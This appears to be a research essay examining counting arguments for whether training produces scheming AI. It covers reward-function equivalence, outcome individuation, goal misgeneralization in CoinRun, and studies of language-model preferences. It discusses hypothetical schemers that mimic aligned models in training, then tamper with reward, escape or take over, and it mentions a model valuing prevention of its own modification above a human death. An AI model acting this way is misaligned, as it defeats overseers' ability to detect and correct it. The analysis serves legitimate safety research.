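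After counting the Pascals, Hubinger makes the number of members matter less in another way, by comparing only the simplest goal in each class. His reason is that if simpler goals are more probable, the simplest one will usually account for much of its class's probability. He imagines a model with three parts: an understanding of the world, a procedure for making plans, and an objective. The first two have to be about equally good in every model that does well, so he compares the objectives. A Christ's objective has to spell out everything the developers want, and a Luther's has to specify a pointer that always leads to the right answer, but a Pascal's can be as short as "paperclips in the long term".

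One reader disputed this in the comments, arguing that a Pascal can do well in training only if its world model contains a description of what the developers want. A Christ's objective could then refer to that description, and might be about as short as the Pascal's. The objection seems strong, because Hubinger's Luther works by pointing at something the model has learned. If that keeps a Luther's objective short, it isn't obvious why an aligned model should need a much longer objective than a schemer.

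If a Luther can do that cheaply, it isn't obvious why an aligned model should need a much longer objective than a schemer.

### Counting the things a model pursues

Carlsmith describes the argument in Xu's *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* (2020) as a counting argument about the things a model is optimizing for instead of about classes of model. Xu starts with a random model that explicitly pursues the training objective and asks how likely it is to be deceptive. He argues that a powerful model will pursue many things, most of them only as a means to something else. From this he infers that, for any given objective, most of the models that pursue it do so as a means. Most models that pursue the training objective would therefore be pursuing it for the sake of some other goal.

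The step where Xu reverses the claim doesn't always work. Imagine a hundred models, each with a different final goal, that all pursue the same nine means, such as money, knowledge and staying switched on. Each model pursues ten things, nine of them as means, so 90% of the models' pursuits are instrumental. But there are 109 different objectives, and for 100 of them, the only model that pursues the objective does so as a final goal. Xu's conclusion therefore holds for a shared means such as money but fails for a final goal such as collecting stamps.

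Xu's argument therefore works only if the training objective is more like money than like stamps. This will be true if scheming is a good strategy for a great many final goals, since all of those goals would then lead a model to pursue the training objective. But that condition is the second premise of Carlsmith's argument, so we again have to ask how many final goals there are.

Xu's starting point also depends on how finely we divide a plan, because a plan has no fixed number of steps. If we split each of the nine means into three (making money, for example, into finding work, doing it and getting paid), each model pursues 28 things, and the instrumental share rises from 90% to about 96%.

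### Where misalignment begins

People also disagree about where to draw the line between aligned and misaligned goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that on a common definition, a system is misaligned if it has any goal that is undesirable from a human point of view. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. We should expect AI systems to be misaligned in this sense, but that would hardly be alarming.

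Suppose a model's attitude to green tea can be wrong by any whole number from −50 to 50, and we give all 101 settings equal weight. If only zero counts as aligned, the probability of misalignment is 100/101, or about 99%. If errors of up to 10 in either direction also count as aligned, the probability falls to 80/101, or about 79%. If only errors above 45 in either direction count as misaligned, it is 10/101, or about 10%. The settings and their weights stay the same, and only the definition of alignment changes. A strict definition counts every near miss as misaligned, and near misses can easily outnumber all the other settings.

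Thorstad suggests two stricter definitions of misalignment for anyone arguing that it leads to catastrophe. In catastrophic underweighting, a system treats some kinds of human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. In rapid swamping, a system values some goal so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the disempowerment of humanity. The tea enthusiast is unlikely to meet either definition.

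Drawing the line for misalignment further out doesn't always make misalignment improbable, because a model has more than one value to get right. If it has ten values, and each independently has a 10/101 chance of being seriously wrong, the chance that at least one is seriously wrong is about 65%. With twenty values, it is about 88%. The result depends on how many values there are. Deciding whether green tea and black tea are one value or two is the same kind of problem as deciding whether steel paperclips and brass paperclips are one goal or two.

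The number of schemers depends on a similar choice. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Hubinger's Pascals each have a single goal and nothing to restrain them. Suppose instead that each of the 95 schemer goals in the table can come with no objection to deceiving people, a moderate objection or a strong one, and that only models with no objection scheme. There are now 285 combinations, 95 of which produce schemers. If the other 190 also earned high reward, the probability of a schemer would fall from 95% to 95/290, or about 33%. They might not, because developers would have an obvious reason to keep training a model that wants paperclips and refuses to hide it.

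## When two reward functions express the same goal

When goals are listed in words, the reader has to decide whether wanting steel paperclips and wanting brass ones are one goal or two. Economists and machine-learning researchers usually write goals as numbers, and they have exact rules for when different numbers express the same goal. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent wants more. A reward function gives a number to each step the agent takes.

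Suppose one model assigns utilities of 2 to paperclips, 1 to staples and 0 to stamps, and another assigns them 25, 15 and 5. The second set of numbers is ten times the first plus five. This is a positive affine transformation, which replaces every utility *u* with *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive. It doesn't change any choice, even between gambles. For example, both models are indifferent between getting staples for sure and a coin flip between paperclips and stamps. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that only positive affine transformations preserve every preference between gambles. So if two goals are the same whenever they lead to the same choices between gambles, a goal is an equivalence class of utility functions, the set of all those related by positive affine transformations.

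### Four ways to change a reward function

A reward function can change in more ways than a utility function and still express the same goal, because extra reward at one step can cancel out at another. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes matter for which purposes. They assume a world with finitely many states and actions. In state *s* the agent takes action *a*, the world moves to state *s*′ with some probability, and the agent receives the reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′). Later rewards count for less, so a reward after *t* steps is multiplied by γ^*t*, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. A policy specifies how likely the agent is to take each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward.

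The simplest change is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. A less obvious one is potential shaping. It gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds a term to the reward:

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains why designers use this form. If they give a soccer-playing agent a simple bonus for touching the ball, it may learn to touch the ball over and over instead of trying to win. Suppose instead that the bonus comes from a potential that is 10 while the agent is touching the ball and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. Touching the ball adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Losing contact on the next step adds −10, or −9 after discounting, so the net gain is zero. If the agent stays in contact, it loses 1 on every later step, and those losses also total −9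 after discounting. Whatever the agent does, shaping changes its total reward by minus the potential of the starting state, so it can't make one policy better than another.

A third change, S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. For example, an assistant might be able to phone its user, who answers half the time. One reward function gives 1 for calling, whether or not the user answers. Another gives 2 if the user answers and 0 otherwise. Calling has an expected reward of 1 in both cases, so each function is an S′-redistribution of the other. Most people would still say the first describes the goal of making calls and the second the goal of reaching the user.

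The broadest of the four is the optimality-preserving transformation, which only has to keep the same best actions in every state. One picks a new value Ψ(*s*) for each state, then chooses rewards so that an action's expected reward, plus γ times the expected Ψ of the next state, equals Ψ(*s*) if the action was optimal before and is less than Ψ(*s*) if it wasn't. The gap can be any size, so an action that was slightly worse than the best one can become disastrous.

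### Which changes affect behaviour

Whether these changes alter a goal depends on what we want to know about the agent. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses better actions more often but doesn't always choose the best. It takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β*A*), where *A* is 0 for the best action and, for any other action, minus the expected reward lost by taking it. The parameter β controls how sensitive the agent is to these losses. Skalse and colleagues proved that the only changes to the reward function that leave this policy unchanged are potential shaping, S′-redistribution, and combinations of the two.

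Positive scaling changes the policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent. If the agent's inverse temperature β is 1 and the worse of two actions earns 1 unit less reward, the agent takes the better one about 73% of the time. Doubling every reward raises this to about 88%, but it wouldn't affect an agent that always takes the best action. The transformations that leave the set of optimal policies unchanged are exactly the optimality-preserving ones, which include positive scaling and the other three kinds of change.

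Under an intermediate rule, two reward functions express the same goal if they rank all policies in the same order. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports that this happens if and only if the functions differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling.

| Change to the reward function | Boltzmann-rational policy | Ranking of all policies | Set of optimal policies |
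|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Same | Same | Same |
| S′-redistribution | Same | Same | Same |
| Positive scaling | Different, unless all actions tie | Same | Same |
| Any other optimality-preserving change | Different | Different | Same |

Each of the last three columns gives a rule for when two reward functions express the same goal, and the rules get coarser from left to right. The theorems show which reward functions each rule merges, but they give no reason to prefer one rule over another.

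Under any of these rules, counting reward functions one by one counts the same goal many times. In a world with ten states and four actions, a reward function consists of 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 numbers. The Boltzmann-rational policy depends on only 30 quantities, which are how far three of the actions fall short of the best one in each state. The reward function can vary in 370 other independent ways without changing this policy. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that even a very small region around a reward function contains infinitely many shaped versions that rank policies identically.

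*STARC* (2023) describes how to pick one standard reward function from each class of functions that differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution. This removes the duplicates but leaves infinitely many standard functions, so counting them still requires a measure. It also may not change the balance between aligned and misaligned goals much. Every class has 370 dimensions, so merging its members is similar to undoing a split that divided every cell into the same number of parts.

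Merging reward functions by their optimal policies instead gives a finite number of classes, which can be counted. In each state, any non-empty set of the four actions could be optimal, so there are 15 possibilities per state and 15^10, or about 577 billion, classes. But the classes differ greatly in size. A class with a single best action in every state occupies a region with all 400 dimensions, while the class in which every action ties has only 370. Weighting the classes equally would give both the same probability.

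### The same goal in one environment but not another

Two of the four changes depend on how the world responds to the agent's actions. Suppose the assistant's user used to answer half the time, but gets a better phone and now answers 90% of the time. The expected reward for calling is still 1 under the function that rewards making calls, but it rises to 1.8 under the function that rewards getting through. If the assistant could send an email for a reward of 1.5 instead, it would email under the first function and call under the second. The two functions expressed the same goal before the user changed phones, but they no longer do.

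The difference can be arbitrarily large. A reward of −125.25 when the user answers and 127.25 when the user doesn't also gives calling an expected value of 1 if the two are equally likely, but −100 if the user answers 90% of the time. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the probabilities of an action's results differ between two environments, some S′-redistribution in the first can give that action any expected reward in the second. The result requires rewards that can vary with the next state, because rewards that depend only on the current state and action leave nothing to redistribute.

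Potential shaping doesn't have this problem, because it preserves the optimal choices under any transition probabilities as long as the discount rate stays the same. If "the same goal" means the same choices in many environments, we can therefore still count shaped reward functions as the same goal, but we have to separate many redistributed ones. Whether two reward functions count as one goal or two depends on which environments we consider. If we consider only the training environment, we group together reward functions that favor the same choices in training but different ones afterwards.

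### Three outcomes and four shares

A much smaller example shows how these choices affect a count. Suppose there are three possible futures: A, which the developers want, and B and C, which they don't. A model assigns each a utility of 0, 1 or 2, and we call its goal aligned if A alone has the highest utility.

A, B and C can each have utility 0, 1 or 2, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 utility functions. A function is aligned if A is the only best outcome. If A has utility 1, B and C must both have 0, which gives one function. If A has utility 2, B and C can each have 0 or 1, which gives four more. So 5 of the 27 functions are aligned, or about 19%.

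Suppose we count two functions as one goal if they put the outcomes in the same order, with ties allowed. There are 13 of these weak orderings: six without ties, six in which two outcomes tie, and one in which all three do. A is alone at the top in three of them, so the aligned share is 3/13, or about 23%. Merging functions that differ by a positive affine transformation gives the same 13 classes, but only because a scale from 0 to 2 has too few values for the spacing to vary. On a scale from 0 to 3, the middle outcome can also be closer to the top or to the bottom, which gives 25 classes. Seven of them are aligned, or 28%.

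If we rule out ties, there are six strict orderings, and A comes first in two of them, or 33%. Under the rule based on optimal policies, only the set of best outcomes matters, and there are seven possible sets (A, B, C, the three pairs and all three together). A alone is one of the seven, or about 14%.

These rules all treat A, B and C equally. The shares differ because the rules give different weights to ties for first place. The three outcomes split the remaining probability equally, so if a tie has probability *t*, the aligned share is (1 − *t*)/3. Ties for first place make up 4/7 of the sets of best outcomes, 12/27 of the utility functions, 4/13 of the weak orderings and none of the strict ones.

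The results also depend on our having counted every tie as misaligned. If a model instead counts as aligned whenever A is among its best outcomes, the aligned share for sets of best outcomes goes from the lowest of the four to the highest, at 4/7 (57%). The share rises to 14/27 (52%) for utility functions and 6/13 (46%) for weak orderings, and stays at 33% for strict orderings.

### Describing the unwanted futures in more detail

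How we list the outcomes affects the aligned share more than how we treat ties. With *n* outcomes there are *n*! strict orderings, and A comes first in (*n* − 1)! of them, so the aligned share is 1/*n*. If C is a future full of paperclips, we could split it into ten futures, each with a different kind of paperclip. That makes 12 outcomes and lowers the share from 1/3 to 1/12, although nothing about the model or the world has changed. The table gives the aligned share, where A must again be the only best outcome.

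| What counts as one goal | A, B and C | C split in two | C split in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A utility function with values 0, 1 and 2 | 5/27 (19%) | 1/9 (11%) | 0.4% |
| A weak ordering | 3/13 (23%) | 13/75 (17%) | 5.8% |
| A strict ordering | 2/6 (33%) | 1/4 (25%) | 1/12 (8.3%) |
| A set of best outcomes | 1/7 (14%) | 1/15 (6.7%) | 1/4,095 (0.02%) |

Splitting outcomes has much the same effect as splitting goals, which can make the aligned share any fraction between 0 and 1. If we divide A into *a* versions, so that there are *n* outcomes in total, and call a strict ordering aligned when any version of A comes first, the aligned share is *a*/*n*. Someone who divided the good futures finely and counted all the paperclip futures as one outcome would find that most goals are aligned.

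More careful assumptions about ignorance don't remove the problem. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) models an agent with unknown goals by randomly drawing its utility function over a finite list of outcomes. His main assumption is symmetry, which means that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes leaves the probability the same, though not all functions need to be equally likely. He also assumes that no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

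By symmetry, each of the *n* outcomes on the list has the same chance of being the only best one. At most one of them can be, so the probability that it is A is at most 1/*n*. For 12 outcomes, that limit is 8.3%, whatever we assume about ties or the spacing of utilities. But symmetry doesn't determine which outcomes should be on the list.

A model might be indifferent between the ten kinds of paperclip. If it certainly is, they always tie in its ordering, and A still comes first a third of the time. If there is a 10% chance that it distinguishes all of them and a 90% chance that it distinguishes none, the aligned share is 0.1 × 1/12 + 0.9 × 1/3, or about 31%, assuming no other ties. This seems a reasonable way to limit the effect of splitting, but choosing the 10% requires some knowledge of what trained models tend to care about.

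### When a difference makes a different outcome

Philosophers have a related problem with preferences that seem circular. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome describes Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that turning down mountaineering to stay at home would be cowardly. If staying at home as a coward and staying at home without cowardice are different outcomes, his preferences are not circular. But anyone's circular preferences can be removed this way, so if every such distinction is allowed, the rule against circular preferences excludes nothing.

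Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. This may not stop us from dividing paperclip futures endlessly, because the argument for expecting varied AI goals usually assumes that an intelligent system could want almost anything. If it can be rational to prefer brass paperclips to steel ones, Broome's rule counts them separately, and it will also separate paperclips made on Tuesdays from those made on other days.

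A stricter view of rational preference would merge more outcomes, though perhaps too many. Broome ties the differences that matter to how good the outcomes are. If a world of paperclips and a world of staples are equally worthless, they might count as one outcome, even though a model's goals could strongly favor one over the other. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, objects that it is often unclear which differences qualify. Suppose Maurice avoids staying at home because he would feel silly watching a documentary about mountains after refusing to climb one. To decide whether this feeling makes the outcome different, we first need to know whether it is a good enough reason for a preference.

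In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) would instead include everything relevant to the agent in the description of a decision. This is sensible for analysing Maurice, who can tell us what he cares about. It is less useful for counting the goals of a model that doesn't exist yet, since we would have to know the model's goal before we could list the outcomes. A model whose goal depends on the metal in its paperclips would also need a different list from one whose goal doesn't, and a count needs a single list for all the models.

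Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, considers a rule like Broome's for the principle of indifference itself. In his example, the first option pays 8 in one state of the world and 2 in the other, and the second pays 1 and 7. If the states are equally probable, the first option is better on average, by 5 to 4. If the second state is split into two identical ones and all three states are equally probable, the second option is better by 5 to 4. Gustafsson proves that any rule for choosing under ignorance that meets four other plausible conditions will also be sensitive to such splits, so abandoning equal probabilities doesn't avoid the problem.

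He suggests treating two states as different only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them, and two outcomes as the same only if rationality requires indifference between them. He admits that this would "probably explode the number of states", because almost any split will make a difference to the outcome of some possible option.

The same issue affects what a randomly chosen goal would lead an agent to do. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to each of finitely many worlds, or ways things could be for all Sia knows. Gallow assumes that we expect every world to satisfy her desires equally well, that our uncertainty is symmetric around this expectation, and that learning how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about the others. The last assumption gives splitting an especially large effect,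 because a world of steel paperclips and a world of brass ones get independent values, just as a world of paperclips and a world of poetry would.

Gallow also distinguishes small worlds, which can leave out what Sia chose, from grand worlds, which always include it. Suppose Sia can bring about any one of three small worlds for certain, or take a gamble among them. The gamble can never be better than all the certain options, because she could choose the world she likes best. But in grand worlds, getting something by gambling is a different outcome from getting it for certain, and she might enjoy the suspense. Gallow proves that with these four options, she then chooses the gamble with a probability of at least 1/8. He prefers grand worlds because real agents can care about how they get things.

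Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards choices that leave her more choices later, but not towards acquiring resources in general. Thorstad takes this to mean that arguments for power-seeking need more substantive assumptions about what AI systems want. Even the bias Gallow finds depends on how we list the outcomes. In one of his examples, Sia is offered a different prize each day and can take it or wait for the next. Suppose instead that the first prize is a lamp and the next four are identical mugs, and that she has to take the last mug if she has refused everything else. Suppose also that our uncertainty about her desires is the same for every world. If we list only a lamp and a mug, she waits on the first day with probability 1/2. If we list the mugs separately because she would get them on different days, she waits with probability 4/5.

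## Sorting goals by behaviour or by internal representation

Under behavioural equivalence, two goals count as one if a model would act the same way with either of them in every situation on some list. This rule can be applied without a utility function or any knowledge of the network's internals. But two goals, like two reward functions, can favour the same choices in one environment and different choices in another, so the number of goals depends heavily on which situations someone chooses to list.

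### Adding situations to the list

The earlier table contains 100 invented goals: one training saint, three misgeneralized goals, one reward seeker and 95 schemers. Assume that a model with any of these goals would collect coins in the same way during training. If the list of situations contains only training situations, all 100 goals fall into one class, so there are no separate schemers to count.

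If we add situations that contain other gold things, such as cupcakes, while the model still believes it is in training, the three misgeneralized models act differently from the rest and, we can assume, from each other. The saint, the reward seeker and the schemers still go for the coins, so they stay in one class. If we also add situations in which the model can safely tamper with its reward or escape, the reward seeker tampers, the schemers escape and the saint keeps collecting coins. The schemers now have a class of their own. They separate from each other only if we also add situations after a takeover, when one would make paperclips and another stamps. The last column gives every class equal weight.

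| Situations on the list | Classes | Classes of schemers | Schemers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | None separate | Undefined |
| Also other gold things | 4 | None separate | Undefined |
| Also safe chances to tamper or escape | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Also life after a takeover | 100 | 95 | 95% |

Adding a situation can split a class but never merge two, so the number of classes never falls. The schemers' share of the classes, however, can rise or fall. If the developers are training a helpful assistant, asking what a saint would do with unlimited power might split the saint class into the 20 variants described earlier, which would lower the schemers' share from 95% to about 80%. It would be hard to justify asking this question about schemers but not about saints.

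The 17% figure also depends on all schemers trying to escape in the same circumstances. Suppose a successful escape is worth 1 to a schemer, a failed one is worth 0, and staying put is worth *v*. The schemer tries to escape when its chance of success is greater than *v*. If *v* is 0.1 for some goals, 0.5 for others and 0.9 for the rest, then adding escape opportunities with 30% and 70% chances of success to the situations being compared divides the schemers into three classes. Their share of the classes rises to 3/8, or about 38%, even when only behaviour before a takeover is counted.

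All 100 goals lead to the same behaviour in training, so reward can't favour one over another. But *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that they can still lead to radically different outcomes after deployment. Developers who want to prevent a takeover need the distinctions in the third row of the table, and the 95% figure comes from the fourth row.

### Moving the coin

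The coin experiment mentioned earlier used CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player has to get past obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on computer-generated levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. On these levels, the goals "get the coin", "go right" and "go to the wall" all lead to the same behaviour.

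When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. This agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, so the trained agent seems to have picked up most of its coins in passing. It may have done slightly better than the baseline only because it was better at staying alive.

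Langosco and colleagues largely fixed this by moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels, and moving it in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. But a small amount of variety isn't always enough. In a similar experiment with a maze, Langosco and colleagues first put cheese in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. When they let the cheese appear in a region around the corner instead, the agent still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large.

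Their formal definition of a behavioural goal shows what such tests can establish. The probability that an agent has goal *R*, given that it took path τ, is proportional to

*p*(τ | *R*) × η(*R*),

where *p*(τ | *R*) is the probability that an agent with goal *R* would take that path, and η(*R*) is the probability we gave to *R* beforehand. On an ordinary level, an agent is as likely to take a given path whether it wants the coin or wants to go right, so watching it leaves the odds where they were. If the coin is off to one side, an agent that wants to go right might have a 90% chance of running past it, and one that wants the coin a 5% chance. Seeing the agent run past then multiplies the odds in favour of "go right" by 18. We still need the earlier odds, which a count was supposed to supply, and Langosco and colleagues say that it is generally hard to define useful ones.

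A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay doubted that we can learn much about scheming from CoinRun, whose agents are nowhere near capable of it. This seems right. An agent that merely goes right loses reward when the coin moves. A schemer that understood its training would fetch the coin wherever it was, because any final goal would give it a reason to. More varied levels can therefore distinguish agents that want the coin from agents that want to go right, but not saints from schemers, since both would fetch the coin.

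The CoinRun agent also shows that behaviour and internal representations can suggest different goals. It had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward, and the actor learned from the critic's estimates. The critic gave its highest estimates at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference, so it seemed to assign high value to the end wall. Langosco and colleagues then made that wall permeable. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall would have stopped there, but this one went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

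The agent's training rewarded getting the coin, its critic valued the wall, and its actor went right. Since only the actor chooses moves, "go right" is probably the best description of the agent's goal. But someone who had found the critic's estimates inside the network, and had never tested the agent with a permeable wall, could easily have concluded that the wall was the agent's real goal.

### Goals as causes or as descriptions

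Belrose and Pope think that people who worry about scheming tend to assume goal realism, the view that a model's goal is more basic than its behaviour and explains it. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals is a way of sorting patterns of behaviour. On this view, a model learns many rules of thumb triggered by different contexts, and people may or may not find it convenient to sum these up as a goal.

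Goal realism is easiest to picture as a goal slot. Carlsmith notes that some analyses treat a model as having an engine for achieving goals and a separate slot that holds the goal, so that changing what is in the slot immediately redirects the engine towards the new goal. If models are like this, we can count the possible contents of the slot without choosing a list of situations. If those contents are all equally likely, we would get something like the 95% in the table. Belrose and Pope suggest that this picture would also meet the philosopher Michael Huemer's condition that the principle of indifference be applied only to whatever is most basic in an explanation. A goal reductionist can count only patterns of behaviour, so the answer depends on which situations are listed.

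Belrose and Pope argue that behaviour comes first because goals supervene on it, meaning that an agent's goal can't change without a change in what the agent would do in some possible situation. Anyone who denies this has to accept differences between goals that have no practical consequences. Belrose and Pope take supervenience as a sign that behaviour is more basic than goals. They add that goals less clearly supervene on brain states alone, since a change in an agent's surroundings might change its goal without changing its brain. They admit that the argument isn't airtight.

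Supervenience seems plausible, but it doesn't show that behaviour is more basic. An object's weight can't change without changing what some possible scale would read, yet the weight explains the reading. Supervenience also does little to reduce the number of goals, because "some possible situation" includes situations after a takeover, when the 95 schemers would do 95 different things. Someone who thinks goals are nothing more than patterns of behaviour could therefore still count 95 schemers.

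Belrose and Pope use a shorter list when they discuss a frog. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that little black dots in the air are quite often flies, so a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots snap at the same things and eat equally well. Natural selection therefore cannot favour one aim over the other, which Fodor considered a serious problem for the theory. Belrose and Pope side with the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, who thinks Fodor was wrong to assume that the frog has a precise inner goal. On their view, evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, which is much easier than giving them a precise goal, and SGD has the same kind of task.

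This seems a good answer for frogs. An experimenter could separate the two aims by flicking black pellets past the frog, but most frogs are never tested this way. The answer is less reassuring about schemers, because a schemer would be looking for a situation in which it would behave differently from a saint. If a deployed model is likely to get a real chance to escape, that chance belongs on the list, but developers can't easily include a convincing one in training. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher commenting on the essay, agreed with Belrose and Pope about the task evolution faces, but called this a very incomplete response to Fodor.

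### Would training build a goal slot?

Belrose and Pope also doubt that training would produce a goal slot. Training a whole network on one task usually works better than assembling it from separate, reusable parts. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that fully separating goals from the means of achieving them is inefficient. The model would have to keep information that only other goals might need, such as how to find cheese when it will only ever fetch coins, and it couldn't take shortcuts that work for only one goal.

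Even a model with an explicit internal objective might not pursue that objective in any general way. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for *N* possible plans for an operation, estimates each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They think that as *N* grows, the system would find plans that exploit flaws in the estimates, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than become more ruthless about avoiding lawsuits. Two hospitals could use the same estimator with different language models and get very different behaviour. We would count one goal if we sorted by internal objective and two if we sorted by behaviour.

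The example does depend on a weak estimator. Wentworth agreed that an internal goal needn't correspond neatly to anything in the world, but he expected evolution, SGD and similar processes to make it correspond roughly.

He disagreed more strongly about reductionism and slots. He argued that reducing goals to some mechanism inside the model would be just as valid as reducing them to behaviour. He also pointed out that organisms are very modular, even though evolution optimizes whole organisms much as SGD trains whole networks. One of the essay's authors replied that modularity was too vague a concept to be useful here, and that behaviourism makes more sense for AI than for people because the equations used in training directly make some actions more likely and others less likely.

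That is a fair description of the equations, but an update makes an action more likely by changing the weights, which also affects what the model does in situations that never came up in training. The internal mechanism therefore matters even if training only scores behaviour.

If Wentworth is right, we should count mechanisms. Two models with the same internal aim would then share a goal even if different beliefs led them to act differently. Nobody can do this count yet, because nobody knows what the mechanism looks like. Wentworth expects something like goal slots eventually, because one general problem-solving procedure is more compact than a separate rule for every problem. He thinks this compactness is also why networks generalise. But he was sceptical that this applies to current architectures, and thought Belrose and Pope's overall point was probably mostly true of language models.

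Another reader asked why a preference for compact solutions would make many goals equally likely, instead of favouring the simplest goal that fits the training. Goal realists face this problem too. A goal slot would give them definite things to count, but they would still need to know how training fills it.

### What language models choose

Researchers have since tested whether language models have stable preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

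Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 apart and both variances are 1, the model chooses the better outcome about 76% of the time.

Larger models fitted this pattern better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with the model preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Larger models' utilities were also more similar to each other. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learn from overlapping data. We wouldn't expect this similarity if training drew each model's goal at random from a very long list. It is some evidence against giving all goals equal probability, but not very strong, because a model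 that was hiding its goals might give the same answers as the others.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these preferences survive a change of task. Five models chose between 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But on average 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, but in none when writing a news article.

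We could say that each of these models has five goals, or one goal whose details depend on the context. If two models agree on the plain questions but write different Reddit posts, behavioural equivalence would group them together when we compare only their answers to the plain questions and separate them when we also compare their posts. Trhlik and colleagues didn't test whether the context changed the models' preferences or only their predictions of what the user expected. A person ghostwriting a Reddit post might also make different choices without changing their own preferences.

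The preferences shown in a model's consistent choices may also have little influence on what else it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks, presented as competitions, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. Judges who couldn't see the promises preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The models could have done better work, because direct instructions to try hard improved it in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. Promises to fund something harmful made the work worse, so the models weren't simply ignoring the promises.

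This is a problem for inferring a schemer's goal from a list of such choices, since a schemer has to work towards its goal and not just rank it highly. But a model might well care about an outcome and still not put extra effort into an essay for it, especially if it doubts that the sponsor exists. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) makes a similar criticism of an earlier comparison of stated and revealed preferences, whose "revealed" choices were also hypothetical. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) instead had models choose between actions with uncertain results. Preferences estimated from these choices described the models' actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did.

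### Looking for goals inside models

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found something that looks a little like a goal slot. They had two models choose between two tasks, then looked for a direction in the models' internal activity that predicted these choices. In the smaller model, Gemma-3-27B, they strengthened this direction for one task and weakened it for the other. The model's chance of choosing a given task was about 99% when they strengthened the direction for that task and about 1% when they weakened it.

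The same direction worked when Gemma was told to play other characters. Harmless tasks scored higher on it than harmful ones for the default assistant, and harmful tasks scored higher for an evil character. Across six characters, steering with it moved the chance of choosing a task from about 5% to about 95% on average. So Gemma seems to reuse part of its mechanism for evaluating options even when its preferences change.

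This is far from showing that a model has a slot that could hold any goal. Steering made a model like one task more, which is much less than giving it a new long-term aim, and it didn't work on the larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B. A probe for Qwen's default preferences was almost useless for predicting those of a version fine-tuned to be a sadist. Several unrelated directions also predicted the choices, so anyone counting representations would have to decide whether these are several goals or several traces of one. And in Gemma, a prompt was enough to change which tasks the model rated highly. If models get their goals from the characters they take on, we should ask which characters training tends to produce before we count everything that a slot could hold.

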